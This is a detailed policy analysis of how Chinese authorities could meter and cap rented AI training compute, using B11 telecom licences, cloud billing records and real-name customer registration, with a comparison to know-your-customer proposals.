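# Metering Rented AI Compute in China Through Cloud Licences and Real-Name Registration

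## What renting AI compute in China involves and what a meter would record

Companies that develop AI models need large numbers of specialised chips, and many rent them instead of buying them. In China the sellers include the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, the state telecom operators, and smaller firms that buy chips to lease them out. A seller generally needs a telecom licence (the B11 licence, for internet data centre business), and a customer has to prove its legal identity before it can buy. Together these rules identify both parties to a rental. A government that holds both names has part of what it needs for a meter, meaning a record of how much compute an identified customer uses. With more work it might also have a cap, an enforceable upper limit on that use.

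"Compute" means both the processing capacity used to train or run AI models and the amount of calculation done with it. The chips that supply it are called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend processors, and the trade calls a single one a card. Training is the long calculation that produces a model or substantially improves it, and a training run is one continuous job of this kind. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Many accelerators can do both, so the hardware alone is not enough to tell what a customer is doing with it.

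### One rental from sign-up to bill

Suppose a start-up wants to train a language model on Alibaba Cloud. It opens an account and verifies its identity. Alibaba Cloud's *Identity verification overview* attributes this requirement to two statutes, the Anti-Telecommunication and Online Fraud Law and the Network Security Law. The quickest method is a face scan by the company's legal representative, which Alibaba Cloud usually approves within minutes. A lone developer can use a personal Alipay account, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Individual identity verification*. Huawei Cloud also requires verification, and under its *Real-Name Authentication Overview*, an unverified customer cannot buy cloud services in mainland China.

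The start-up could now rent a few chips by the minute, but a large training run needs a cluster, which is hundreds or thousands of accelerators on a network fast enough for them to work on one model together. Alibaba sells such clusters under the name Lingjun, and Alibaba Cloud's *Create a resource group and purchase Lingjun intelligent computing resources* describes them as large-scale GPU resources for training and inference. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Billing*, the customer first submits a form with its cluster requirements and confirms that the machines are available. Alibaba then sends a purchase link, and the customer pays at once and then configures the cluster. Alibaba therefore learns the size of the cluster before the customer runs anything on it. For enforcing a cap, the form may matter more than the invoice, because refusing an order at that stage does not interrupt a training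 run.

The rental contract affects who the real user may be. Alibaba Cloud's *PAI灵骏专属条款*, the special terms for Lingjun, in principle restrict the service to the customer's own use. With Alibaba's consent, a customer may hand the cluster to a third party, but the customer is then jointly liable for whatever that party does. The terms also make the purchase confidential but allow disclosure when a court or an administrative department demands it, so they hide a rental from competitors and researchers more than from a regulator.

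Once the cluster is ready, the start-up divides it among its teams. According to Alibaba Cloud, a customer on its platform buys a pool of machines, splits the pool into quotas and ties each quota to a workspace. The teams then submit jobs. Alibaba's training-job service, DLC, charges for jobs on shared machines according to the resources each job occupies and how long it runs. In an Alibaba Cloud example, a 75-second job on one small machine costs 0.042 yuan.

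The usual billing unit for accelerators is the card-hour, one accelerator rented for one hour. In *智能算力服务研究报告(2026 年)* (2026), a study of AI compute services, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, treats the card-hour as a standard unit for trading compute. Actual invoices are more complicated. Huawei Cloud's *ModelArts 计费说明* (2025), the billing manual for its AI platform, multiplies a unit price by the number of machines and the time. Huawei meters pay-as-you-go customers by the second and settles every hour, so a customer who buys a pool of machines at 9:59:30 and deletes it at 10:45:46 pays for 30 seconds in one billing period and 2,746 in the next. Alibaba Cloud bills subscriptions for Lingjun machines at the end of the month and rounds any part-month up to a whole one, although it announced a more flexible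 option in *The Lingjun AI Resource Group supports pay-as-you-go pricing*.

The difference matters because large training runs tend to be billed in the coarser way. Huawei recommends monthly or yearly packages for large-model training because each job runs for so long. It also does not charge separately for compute when jobs run in a pool the customer has reserved. Such a bill measures access to machines, so a developer that reserved 1,000 accelerators for a month and left them idle would receive the same bill as one that ran them day and night.

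### From card-hours to FLOP

Researchers usually state the size of a training run as a total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The conversion from a rental is simple multiplication:

**total FLOP = number of accelerators × seconds × rated speed × utilisation**

Rated speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations an accelerator can perform in a second. It depends on the number format, since chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, so a regulator would have to fix one format for everybody. Utilisation is the share of rated speed a job achieves. It falls short of 100 per cent because chips wait for data and for each other, and because they break down.

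Running 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second (a round figure chosen for the arithmetic), would use 720,000 card-hours and, at full rated speed, perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A more realistic total depends on utilisation. CAICT's *云计算产业发展研究报告(2026 年)* (2026), a study of the cloud industry, reports that better scheduling has raised utilisation in training jobs on thousand-card clusters from below 40 per cent to above 60 per cent. The total would be 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent and 1.6 × 10^24 at 60 per cent. These are rough numbers, and CAICT's figure may measure something other than the share of rated speed, such as the share of time in which chips are busy.

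The seller knows how many accelerators it rented out, for how long, and which model of chip they were. Utilisation depends on the customer's software, so the seller may have to estimate it. Even without that estimate, a regulator can calculate the most compute a customer could have used by assuming 100 per cent utilisation. If that total across all the customer's rentals is below a limit, the customer cannot have broken the limit on rented machines.

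Leaving out the chip model would do more damage. Alibaba's list of machines for training jobs runs from old Nvidia P100s and small T4s to the H20, and includes a card identified only by the code GU50. An hour on some of these cards is worth many times an hour on others, so a ministry that collected only card-hours would be adding up unlike things.

### Four facts and three levels of ambition

To be useful to a regulator, a meter has to link each rental's seller, customer, quantity and purpose.

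The *seller* is the company that supplies the compute, and its licence is the obvious way to start identifying it. The *customer* is the legal person behind the account, and one customer may have several accounts. Alibaba lets an enterprise verify up to ten, and more by arrangement. A regulator would therefore have to add up each company's use across all its accounts and every seller it rents from. It could match these records using the Unified Social Credit Code, which identifies each registered organisation in China and which Alibaba already accepts for enterprise verification. The *quantity* is card-hours with the chip model attached, or an estimate in FLOP.

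Of the things a meter would record, *purpose* would be the least reliable. Even the national split between training and inference is unclear. CAICT writes that more than 70 per cent of demand for AI compute currently comes from training and that inference will take over that share in future. But a footnote to the same passage cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that put training at only 27.4 per cent of China's AI compute in 2025. The two figures may measure different things, but if IDC's forecast is roughly right, most of the card-hours in a national meter would not be for training. Individual rentals are also hard to classify from a bill. Under the Lingjun terms, Alibaba is responsible for the layers below the operating system and the software it supplies, and the customer is responsible for programs above that. A customer that uses Alibaba's own training-job service leaves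 more evidence of what it is doing than one that installs its own tools on reserved machines.

How many of the four facts a government needs depends on what it wants to do.

- **Knowing total capacity.** The government learns how much compute the country has, or how much is for rent. This takes the seller and the quantity, and it can come from occasional surveys. It attributes nothing to any developer.
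- **Knowing each customer's use.** The government learns that a named company rented so many card-hours in a given period, from all sellers combined. This adds the customer, and monthly reports would probably do.
- **Stopping a particular job.** The government blocks or halts one training run and leaves the customer's other work alone. This takes all four facts, and it takes them in time.

The last level differs from the others in its timing. CAICT estimates that very large training runs take several weeks to several months. A month-end bill could arrive after a shorter run has finished, but Huawei's hourly settlement would be fast enough if somebody were monitoring it. Both Alibaba and Huawei can already cut off a cluster when a customer doesn't pay. When a Lingjun customer falls behind, Alibaba suspends all or part of its access and after 15 days releases the machines and deletes the data.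 Huawei gives customers who fall behind 15 days' grace and then freezes their resources. Cutting off a cluster for any other reason, or stopping a single job within it, would be new.

### The authorities

No single body in Beijing is obviously responsible for all four facts. The last column of the table is a judgement about which facts are closest to each authority's current work, and does not imply that the authority has the legal power to demand them.

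| Authority | What it controls | Nearest facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), with a communications administration in each province | Licensing and supervision of telecom and cloud businesses | Seller, and through the seller the customer and quantity |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Online content, data security, and the filing of generative AI services for the public | Purpose, once a model reaches the public |
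| Public security organs (the police) | Cybercrime and the security protection of networks | Customer |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, large investment projects and energy policy | Quantity, as capacity |
| National Data Administration | Data policy and, with other ministries, the national computing network | Quantity, as national totals |

The agencies' remits overlap. CAICT records that the NDRC, MIIT and three other departments jointly issued the policy for a nationwide computing network, and that MIIT followed in 2025 with its own plan for connecting computing resources. The National Data Administration publishes a national count of tokens, the small units of text used to measure the output of model services. A meter would most naturally start with MIIT because it deals directly with the sellers, although it has less reason to know what any customer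 is training.

### Why a government might want this

One motive is safety. If Beijing came to think that models above a certain size were dangerous, limiting the compute for training runs would let it intervene before such a model existed. Another motive is an international commitment. A state that had agreed with others to restrict large training runs would need a way to make its own companies comply, and probably some evidence to show its partners.

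The remaining motive, rationing, does not depend on any view about AI risk. Good accelerators are scarce in China. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that, according to practitioners, Huawei's accelerators trail the leading international chips by roughly two generations and frontier training still relies largely on advanced Nvidia hardware reached through partners abroad. The government may therefore want to know who is using the good chips at home and direct those chips to the projects it favours. Official language so far fits this motive best. The Government Work Report for 2026, as CAICT quotes it, calls for stronger monitoring and scheduling of compute across the country, in the same sentence as support for public cloud services. Scheduling here means matching supply with demand, which is quite different from ordering a developer to stop.

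### Whether China has a compute threshold for training

A limited English-language search in October 2026 found no Chinese rule that sets a compute threshold for training, but it could have missed a ministry notice or local rule in Chinese. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 1,000 accelerators in the example above would need about 290 days to reach that threshold, and 10,000 would need about 29 days.

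China's existing rules apply to AI services and model releases rather than to the use of compute. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the generative AI measures of August 2023 apply to services that generate content for the public in China, regardless of how much compute went into the model. A commentary in Compliance Week likewise places China's point of control at a model's release, through a filing system that Beijing has run since 2023, and by release the developer has already used the compute.

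A threshold could still come with new legislation. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* lists no dedicated AI law in force. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that the new Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law calls for stronger risk prevention and security supervision of AI but sets no detailed duties. According to the same guide, the National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft.

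## Identifying the sellers through telecom licences

MIIT licenses the companies that sell computing over a network, so it already has one of the lists needed to meter rented compute. The legal basis is the Telecommunications Services Classification Catalogue, which sorts telecom businesses into coded categories that determine which licence a company must hold. Companies that rent out accelerators usually fall under category B11.

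### What the B11 category covers

*互联网数据中心全解读*, an industry guide by the law firm Zhong Lun, reproduces the catalogue's definition of internet data centre business, which has an older and a newer part. The older part covers companies that use machine-room facilities to house and maintain customers' servers, or to rent out servers, storage space, communication lines and bandwidth.

The newer part dates from December 2015, when MIIT added cloud computing to the catalogue as "internet resource collaboration service". A company provides this service if it uses data-centre equipment and resources to supply data storage, an environment for developing internet applications, or the deployment and management of such applications. It must supply these over the internet or another network, with features such as access at any time, use on demand, expansion at any time and sharing.

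Lawyers have disagreed about whether the newer part of the definition covers renting out bare machines with no software platform on top, which the trade calls infrastructure as a service. Morrison & Foerster's *China Looks To Tighten The Regulation Of Cloud Services* (2017) argued that it might not. *Unlocking the Cloud* (Mok, Qi and Sek, 2018) said that it does, and that it also covers platforms for developers. The dispute matters little for a regulator interested in accelerators, because the seller needs a B11 licence on either reading. The older part of the definition expressly includes renting out servers, and Morrison & Foerster expected MIIT to place bare machines in the broader data centre category anyway.

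Gong and Luo write in *Navigating Regulatory Regime of Data Centres in China (I)* that a company needs no licence if it leases only the building, with its power supply, cooling, fire protection and security. Such a landlord could host a very large cluster without appearing on MIIT's list, although a tenant that sells computing from the building should appear there.

### Whether the rules changed in 2025 or 2026

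The 2015 catalogue still appears to be in force. Zhong Lun notes that MIIT's 2019 amendment only added an entry for 5G mobile service. The industry plan for 2026 to 2030, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), calls only for studying a revision. A Telecommunications Law could eventually replace the regulations on which the licences rest. The national legislature's standing committee (NPCSC) lists that law as a preparatory project in its 2026 work plan, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), which means that officials are to research and draft it and the committee may review it if the work goes well.

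Licensing procedures are changing faster than the licence categories. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai unveils plan to improve telecom business environment* (2026), the city's communications administration announced a 15-point plan in February that includes simpler approvals for value-added telecom services, the group to which B11 belongs. The national plan also provides for AI-assisted approvals and electronic licences. In return, officials would monitor companies more closely after approval. They would keep a digital file on each company, use models to detect signs of violations, and share a data platform with the provincial administrations. Those files would be an obvious place to record how many accelerators each seller has, but the plan describes them as a way to police market conduct and does not connect them with computing capacity.

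### Getting and keeping a licence

An applicant must set up a company before applying for the telecom licence. If the company's facilities are all in one province, it applies to that province's communications administration and needs registered capital of at least 1 million yuan. A company that operates across several provinces applies to MIIT and needs at least 10 million yuan. According to Gong and Luo, the company also needs suitable funds and staff, the necessary sites and facilities, a technical plan, and the ability to serve customers over the long term. Neither the company nor its main investors and managers may be on MIIT's list of dishonest telecom operators.

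MIIT or its local branch inspects an applicant's facilities and equipment on site, according to White & Case's *Breaking barriers*, a 2025 briefing for foreign investors. The switching and routing equipment needs its own network access licence, and a newly established foreign-invested company must prove that it has paid social security for at least three employees for a month. Licensees must also install an information security system. These checks can expose a company that exists only on paper. But apart from the higher capital minimum for working across provinces, the requirements don't depend on the size of the business, so a company with one rack of accelerators could hold the same licence as a company with 10,000 of them.

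The review takes up to 60 days, and the licence lasts five years. If MIIT attached a reporting duty only to new and renewed licences, some existing holders would not have to report for almost five years. A notice to all holders would avoid this delay.

After approval, oversight relies largely on reports from the companies. Mok and colleagues explain that MIIT's revised permit measures of 2017 replaced the annual inspection with an annual report that companies file online, and introduced a credit system with a blacklist. Annual reports are much too infrequent to catch a training run, but they could include an inventory of accelerators by model and site, since a seller's stock changes more slowly than its bookings.

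The penalties for selling without a licence are heavy, at least on paper. Under Article 69 of the Telecommunications Regulations, the authorities can confiscate the illegal income of a company that operates without a licence or outside the scope of its licence, and fine it three to five times that income. If the illegal income is zero or below 50,000 yuan, the fine is between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. In serious cases the authorities can also suspend the business. A reseller that had earned 10 million yuan from unlicensed rentals would lose the 10 million and owe another 30 to 50 million. Fines this large should deter a company that expects to be caught, so the harder problem for a regulator is probably finding unlicensed sellers.

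### Which AI rentals need a licence

The catalogue does not mention accelerators or model training, but a Chinese law firm's September 2026 analysis, published on Mondaq, breaks the definition of internet resource collaboration into four conditions and applies them to AI compute.

- The seller uses equipment and resources in a data centre. A GPU cluster in a computing centre, with its network and storage, normally qualifies.
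- The customer reaches the equipment over the internet or another network. A private line, a virtual private network or a programming interface is enough.
- The customer can obtain capacity when needed, expand it or share it. Typical signs are billing by the card-hour, automatic scaling and a queue for jobs.
- The seller provides storage, a development environment, or the deployment and management of applications. The law firm finds training environments, job scheduling and the deployment of finished models structurally similar to these.

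The law firm says that if all four conditions hold, the seller should in principle have a B11 licence that covers resource collaboration, though this depends on the actual form of the service. This is one firm's reading and does not bind MIIT.

**A GPU cloud instance** clearly meets all four conditions. The customer rents a virtual machine with one or more GPUs, logs in over the internet, pays for the time used and runs its software in an environment that the seller manages. CAICT also defines AI compute services in words close to the catalogue's, as pooled GPUs and similar chips that customers reach over the internet and use on demand.

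**A dedicated cluster** is a less clear case, and it matters more because large training runs need one. A developer that reserves 1,000 accelerators for a year, and can't add or return any, is hardly using them "on demand". The law firm still includes dedicated pools among the services to test, and a queue for the customer's own jobs may satisfy the "on demand" condition. If it doesn't, the older part of the B11 definition still applies, because the seller is renting out servers from a machine room.

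The choice between the two parts affects the scope of the licence. Gong and Luo describe three versions, which cover data centre business without resource collaboration, resource collaboration alone, or both. A seller with the collaboration-only version could be operating outside its scope if it rents out plain servers. A regulator that searched only for licences that cover collaboration might also miss companies that rent out bare GPU machines.

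**A reseller that owns no chips** may need a licence all the same. The law firm describes a market in which companies buy compute on behalf of others, resell packages of it, or put their own brand on somebody else's platform. To decide whether such a company is really operating the service, it would check:

- who sells the compute and signs the contract;
- who promises availability, delivery dates and queueing rules;
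- who opens accounts, allocates machines and controls scheduling;
- who collects the fee and issues the invoice;
- who responds to faults and security incidents.

The authorities may treat a company that does all of these as the operator, even if every GPU belongs to somebody else. The same questions would help a regulator find the data it needs. Whoever opens the accounts and allocates the machines probably knows how much each customer used, while the owner of the hardware may know only that it rented the whole cluster to one reseller.

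A matching platform brings buyers and sellers together without selling compute itself. If it publishes offers and the two sides contract and settle directly, the law firm places it closer to an information service or a broker. It may need a B25 licence for information services, or a B21 licence for online transaction processing if customers can complete deals on the site. If it sells in its own name, sets the price, collects the money and is responsible for availability, it is a reseller. A meter based only on B11 licences would leave out genuine matching platforms, but this would matter little as long as the supplier behind each deal was licensed and reported the rental.

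A one-off delivery, in which a contractor builds a private GPU cluster, hands over control and leaves, does not need a B11 licence. The customer then has in-house compute, so there is no rental to meter. Because the exemption depends on the handover, a contractor that kept the administrator accounts and charged a monthly fee would have a weaker claim to it. Leasing accelerators for a customer to install in its own building also seems to fall outside B11, since the catalogue describes rental from machine-room facilities, but the law firm does not discuss that arrangement.

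**A group platform opened to affiliates** is a borderline case. A company that buys GPU servers to train its own models is using internal resources and needs no licence, however large the cluster. Many groups share such machines among subsidiaries. The law firm sees a risk once the platform receives something in return for serving users outside the group's consolidated accounts, such as companies in which the group has only a minority stake, business partners or outside research teams. The return need not be cash, so a group that gave a start-up card-hours in exchange for shares could plausibly fall under the rule. The law firm suggests examining the ownership links, billing method and service promises, and restructuring the deal if necessary. This is a weakness for metering, because groups can structure their deals to avoid needing a licence.

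### Borrowed licences

A licence list is useful only if the listed companies run the service themselves. In licence borrowing, an unlicensed company runs the business under a licensed company's name. MIIT tried to address this in a draft notice on the cloud market, which it published on 24 November 2016 for a month of public comment. Norton Rose Fulbright (2016) read the draft as a sign that the government meant to crack down on borrowing and other ways around the licensing rules.

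Foreign cloud companies had the most to lose, since they could rarely obtain a B11 licence themselves. According to a 2017 description by Morrison & Foerster, the foreign company usually supplied its brand and technology to a Chinese licence holder, kept some control over the service through contracts, and took its share of the revenue as fees. Amazon, for example, announced a partnership with the Chinese company Sinnet in August 2016 to offer its cloud services in China. To customers, such a service looked much the same as the foreign company's service elsewhere.

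The draft would have allowed partnerships, but the licence holder would have had to report each one to MIIT. The foreign partner could not have signed contracts with users, and its trademark could not have been the only brand on the service. The draft also prohibited leasing or transferring a licence in any form. Morrison & Foerster found no clear test for when a partnership became a disguised transfer, but thought the risk was real where the Chinese company was merely a front.

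Another provision would have barred telecom companies from supplying infrastructure or connections to cloud operators that lacked the right licence. This would be a practical way for a regulator to enforce the licence rule, because a cloud business cannot serve customers without a connection and only licensed companies may sell it one.

MIIT appears never to have finalised the notice. In February 2018 Mok and colleagues reported that it was still under deliberation because stakeholders disagreed, and they expected publication within months. More than eight years later, the law firm's analysis on Mondaq uses the 2015 catalogue and cites no final version. That omission does not prove that no final version exists, and MIIT may have moved parts of the draft into other rules. Morrison & Foerster noted that a 2006 notice on foreign investment already had similar language on leasing and transferring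 licences, so the prohibition did not depend entirely on the draft. The duty to report partnerships would have been more useful for metering than the prohibition, because it would have given MIIT the name of the company behind the licence holder.

### Layered subletting and the 2017 clean-up

In January 2017 MIIT issued a notice on cleaning up the market for internet access. Zhong Lun records that it covered data centres, internet access and content delivery networks, which store copies of online material close to users. The notice targeted companies that operated without a licence or outside the scope of their licence. It also targeted layered subletting, in which a company rents resources from a licence holder and rents them out again, sometimes through several more intermediaries.

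It is unclear how many sellers MIIT shut down or fined, so the campaign is better evidence that MIIT saw subletting as a problem than that MIIT could detect it. Controlling internet traffic was also a concern at the time, and a campaign against illegal connections can succeed without anyone counting servers. Mok and colleagues describe an MIIT circular from the same month that limited companies' private networks to internal office use and barred anyone from using them to reach blocked foreign websites.

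The trade in scarce GPUs has produced similar chains, which would distort a meter even if every company in them had a licence. Suppose a leasing firm rents 1,000 accelerators for 30 days to a cloud provider, which rents them to a developer. Each seller truthfully reports 720,000 card-hours. A ministry that added up the two reports would count 1.44 million card-hours, twice the actual use, and would list the cloud provider as a large customer although the provider trained nothing. Sellers would therefore have to mark each rental as wholesale or final and name the supplier of the machines.

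An unlicensed company in the middle of the chain causes the opposite error. The licensed supplier reports one big customer, and the developers behind that customer do not appear in the record. One sign would be a small trading company that rents thousands of accelerators but has no model or product that could use them. The company that collects the fee normally issues an invoice, so officials could also compare companies that invoice for compute with the list of B11 holders, if the tax authorities cooperated. Both checks would miss a seller that disguised its rentals as consulting or software development.

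### Foreign-owned data centres

China is testing an exception to its limits on foreign ownership. Morrison & Foerster's *China Pilots Relaxed Foreign Ownership Limits* describes an April 2024 circular that lets wholly foreign-owned companies run data centres and some other telecom services in Beijing, Shenzhen, Hainan and parts of Shanghai. A company's facilities must be in the pilot area where it is registered, but its data centre customers can be anywhere in China. The circular allows the scheme to be suspended if the authorities cannot ensure cybersecurity supervision.

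MIIT approved the first 13 companies for the pilot in February 2025, and White & Case found none that appeared to be a data centre operator. By June 2026 the total had reached 166, according to Xinhua's *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested enterprises for value-added telecom services* (2026), but this figure covers several kinds of telecom service. Participating companies receive a pilot approval instead of an ordinary B11 licence, so MIIT would have to combine the two sets of records to build a register of sellers.

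### What a regulator can learn from the licence files

The files show which companies may sell data centre and cloud services, the scope of each licence, and whether it covers one province or several. MIIT can also identify the main investors and managers, because it has to check them against its list of dishonest operators. It could use this information to send every licensed seller the same reporting order, which is probably the most valuable use of the files for metering.

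The licences are less helpful for finding the relevant sellers. B11 also covers website hosting, ordinary storage and housing customers' servers, so many holders may have no accelerators to rent. A licence's geographical scope also does not show where each cluster is. White & Case notes that a domestic company with a nationwide licence can set up data centres in several provinces, and a customer may be in a different province from the machines it uses.

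The company named on a rental contract may not hold the licence. Mok and colleagues point out that a licence holder may authorise a subsidiary it controls to operate under the parent's licence, so the subsidiary may be selling lawfully without a licence of its own. White & Case describes another common structure, in which a Chinese company holds the licence and a foreign investor's subsidiary owns the building and equipment and leases them to it. The licence holder, the owner of the machines and the company that signs the customer's contract can therefore be three different legal entities.

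To turn the licence list into a register of compute sellers, MIIT would need at least the number and model of accelerators at each site, the company that owns them, and any supplier or reseller between the owner and the final customer. MIIT would have to collect customers' names and card-hours separately, from the sellers' account and billing records.

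## Identifying the customers through real-name registration

Sellers already hold their customers' names because Chinese law requires many network businesses to check customers' identities before serving them. Three statutes, on cybersecurity, terrorism and fraud, impose this duty, but only the fraud law expressly mentions cloud services.

### The three legal duties

The Cybersecurity Law says network operators must require users to give their true identity when signing a contract or confirming a service, and must refuse service to anyone who doesn't. This duty was in Article 24 of the 2017 law and moved to Article 26 when an amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, has almost the same wording as the old text in Cyberday's *Article 24*. The duty applies to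 network access, domain names, phone lines, and services "such as information publication or instant messaging". The list does not mention cloud computing or server rental. A cloud provider probably falls under network access or the open-ended last item, but a company that only rented out GPU machines might dispute that.

Article 21 of the Counter-Terrorism Law, in force since 2016, applies to telecoms, the internet, finance, lodging, long-distance coach travel and vehicle rental. Businesses in these fields must check customers' identities and turn away anyone who refuses the check or whose identity is unclear. China Law & Practice's *PRC Anti-terrorism Law* (2016) summarises the internet field as "internet access", but the Chinese text, *中华人民共和国反恐怖主义法*, has only the word for "internet", which covers cloud providers more easily. Neither mentions cloud or server rental.

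The National People's Congress' *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022), which has applied since December 2022, contains the clearest duty to identify customers. Article 21 lists server hosting, space rental and cloud services, and bars a provider from serving a customer who withholds their real identity. A rented GPU machine should fall under one of these categories however MIIT classifies it for licensing.

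| Law and article | Cloud or server rental named? | Fine for the provider | Fine for responsible staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Art. 26 | No | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the failure or the case is serious | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Counter-Terrorism Law, Art. 21 | No | 200,000 to 500,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the failure; more than 500,000 in serious cases, with no stated maximum | Up to 100,000 yuan; 100,000 to 500,000 in serious cases |
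| Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, Art. 21 | Yes | A warning, public criticism or 50,000 to 500,000 yuan in minor cases; 500,000 to 5 million in serious ones | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan in serious cases |

Under the first two laws, a provider pays no fine for a minor failure if it corrects the failure when told to. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the amended Cybersecurity Law increased fines for violations, but the maximum for an identity failure is still small compared with the price of renting a cluster. At an assumed 10 yuan per card-hour, renting 1,000 accelerators for 30 days would cost 7.2 million yuan, more than the highest fixed maximum in the table. Suspension is a more serious threat, because all three laws let the authorities halt a provider's business in serious cases and revoke its permits in the worst cases.

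It is unclear how often the authorities have used these powers against cloud providers, so the statutory maximum penalties are a poor guide to the risk a careless provider runs.

### Who can use the identity records

The police can already obtain customer records for some purposes. Under Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law, network operators must give technical support to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. The Counter-Terrorism Law also requires technical interfaces and decryption for terrorism cases. The fraud law requires internet companies to help the police collect evidence and to pass on any signs of fraud they discover.

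Routine compute metering would use the same data for a different purpose. Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, allows government departments to use information from their cybersecurity work only for cybersecurity, and officials who break this rule face disciplinary action. Beijing could argue that large AI models are a cybersecurity matter, but a ministry that wanted every customer's name and card-hours each month would have a stronger legal basis under a new rule.

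### The check in practice

The three articles do not prescribe which documents a provider must collect. On its site for international customers, Alibaba Cloud asks a person for a full name, the number of a passport or driver's licence, and images of both sides of the document. A company has to supply:

- its name and country of registration;
- its registration number in that country;
- its registered address;
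- images of both sides of its registration certificate.

Alibaba's review usually takes one or two days. Huawei Cloud's takes one to three working days for a person or a company. Both are slower than the face scan on Alibaba's Chinese site, where Alibaba sends customers who have a Chinese identity card.

When a customer selects a mainland region on Alibaba's purchase page, the system checks whether the account has passed real-name verification and, if it hasn't, sends the customer to the registration page. The requirement also applies to using and renewing a service, which could help a regulator because a developer that rents a cluster month by month needs a verified account each time. However, an account that passed once presumably passes again, so a renewal does not test whether the same people still control it.

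The provider therefore receives the identity details and copies of the documents, but the three identity articles set no period for keeping them. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but these logs record how the network is running and any security incidents, and need not show card-hours.

The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs could also be too short. Suppose a training run takes three months and the developer releases the model four months after it ends. A provider that kept only the minimum would have deleted the logs from the first month of the run by the time of the release. Providers would probably keep invoices and order forms longer, so an investigator who arrived late could still learn who rented the cluster but might struggle to learn what happened on it.

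### The Hong Kong region

The duty applies to cloud regions on the mainland. The Cybersecurity Law covers networks "within the People's Republic of China", and CSET's translators explain that the Chinese term excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

Alibaba Cloud makes the same distinction. In a 2024 version of its international help page, the company recommended the Hong Kong region to a customer who could not complete registration but wanted to serve users on the mainland.

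This was ordinary advice for somebody with a website, since Hong Kong is close to mainland users. A training run doesn't need to be close to any users, so a developer could follow the same advice with less inconvenience, and without giving a false name, provided that Hong Kong had a large enough cluster for rent. Alibaba would still have the account, the payments and the usage data, but a meter that collected only mainland real-name records would miss the rental.

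### Why the company matters more than the person

A face scan identifies a company's legal representative, who may know little about what the company's engineers are training. For a large job, the company's registration is more useful because the same registered name appears on the cluster order, the contract and the invoice, and the Unified Social Credit Code links the company to its rentals elsewhere.

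Companies have their own reasons to register correctly. Huawei Cloud explains that individual accounts belong to the individual and enterprise accounts to the enterprise, and warns that choosing the wrong type can cause trouble if the owner changes, the bill goes unpaid or a dispute arises. A company about to spend millions of yuan on a cluster is unlikely to want the cluster to belong to an employee. An individual account that rented 1,000 accelerators would be unusual enough for the provider to ask questions before delivering them.

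Registration has limits as an identifier. A foreign customer of Alibaba gives the registration number from its home country, so officials would need a separate way to link the customer to any Chinese subsidiary. More importantly, a valid registration proves only that a company exists, not who controls it or whether it has any use for a cluster.

China's national online identity service does little to expose customers who register through shell companies. Article 33 of the fraud law (*中华人民共和国反电信网络诈骗法*) makes the service voluntary for individuals and companies. Providers may also use it to recheck accounts that show signs of fraud. The service could make a stolen identity card less useful, but a shell company's legal representative is a real person and would pass the check.

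### What a draft cybercrime law would add

The Ministry of Public Security's draft law of January 2026, *网络犯罪防治法(征求意见稿)*, would tighten several of these checks. Its progress since then is unclear.

Article 13 would require customers of server hosting and space rental to register their identity, the installation address and the scope of use. If officials accepted an entry such as "model training", the scope of use would serve as a simple declaration of purpose. But Article 13 doesn't cover cloud services, as the fraud law does, so the largest rentals might not require this declaration.

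Article 16 would also require providers to verify users repeatedly after their accounts open, with an extra check after abnormal activity, and to restrict or stop service to users who fail. Article 18 would require providers to limit the number of accounts per customer in line with state rules. Providers that neglected to verify identities would face fines of up to 5 million yuan in serious cases, the same maximum as under the fraud law.

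The draft also mentions compute directly. Article 19 would prohibit anyone from supplying cloud computing or "compute pooling and leasing" to a customer they know is committing crimes online. This would warn compute leasing firms about such customers, but it would not help enforce a cap unless the training run itself were illegal.

### How this differs from know-your-customer checks

Chinese banks already have to find out more about their customers than cloud providers do. Rules for financial institutions that took effect on 1 January 2026, *金融机构客户尽职调查和客户身份资料及交易记录保存管理办法*, follow the "know your customer" (KYC) principle. A bank must verify the customer and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer. It must also consider the customer's characteristics, the nature of its transactions and the risk.

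The same rules cover financial leasing companies. If one bought accelerators and leased them to a developer, it would apparently have to identify the developer's beneficial owners. An ordinary compute leasing firm has no such duty under the real-name articles, even though it might supply the same machines.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed KYC rules for compute providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted the US government to set a compute threshold high enough to spare most customers and to adjust it over time. Above the threshold, providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. They also pointed out that a provider can suspend access to rented compute at any time, whereas a chip is hard to take back after a sale.

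In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule. The department's May 2025 guidance focused on export controls and military or weapons-related uses, which is much narrower than a general register of large customers.

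| | Real-name registration for cloud services in China | Due diligence by Chinese banks | US proposals of 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial owners | Not required | Required | Required for foreign customers in the 2024 proposal |
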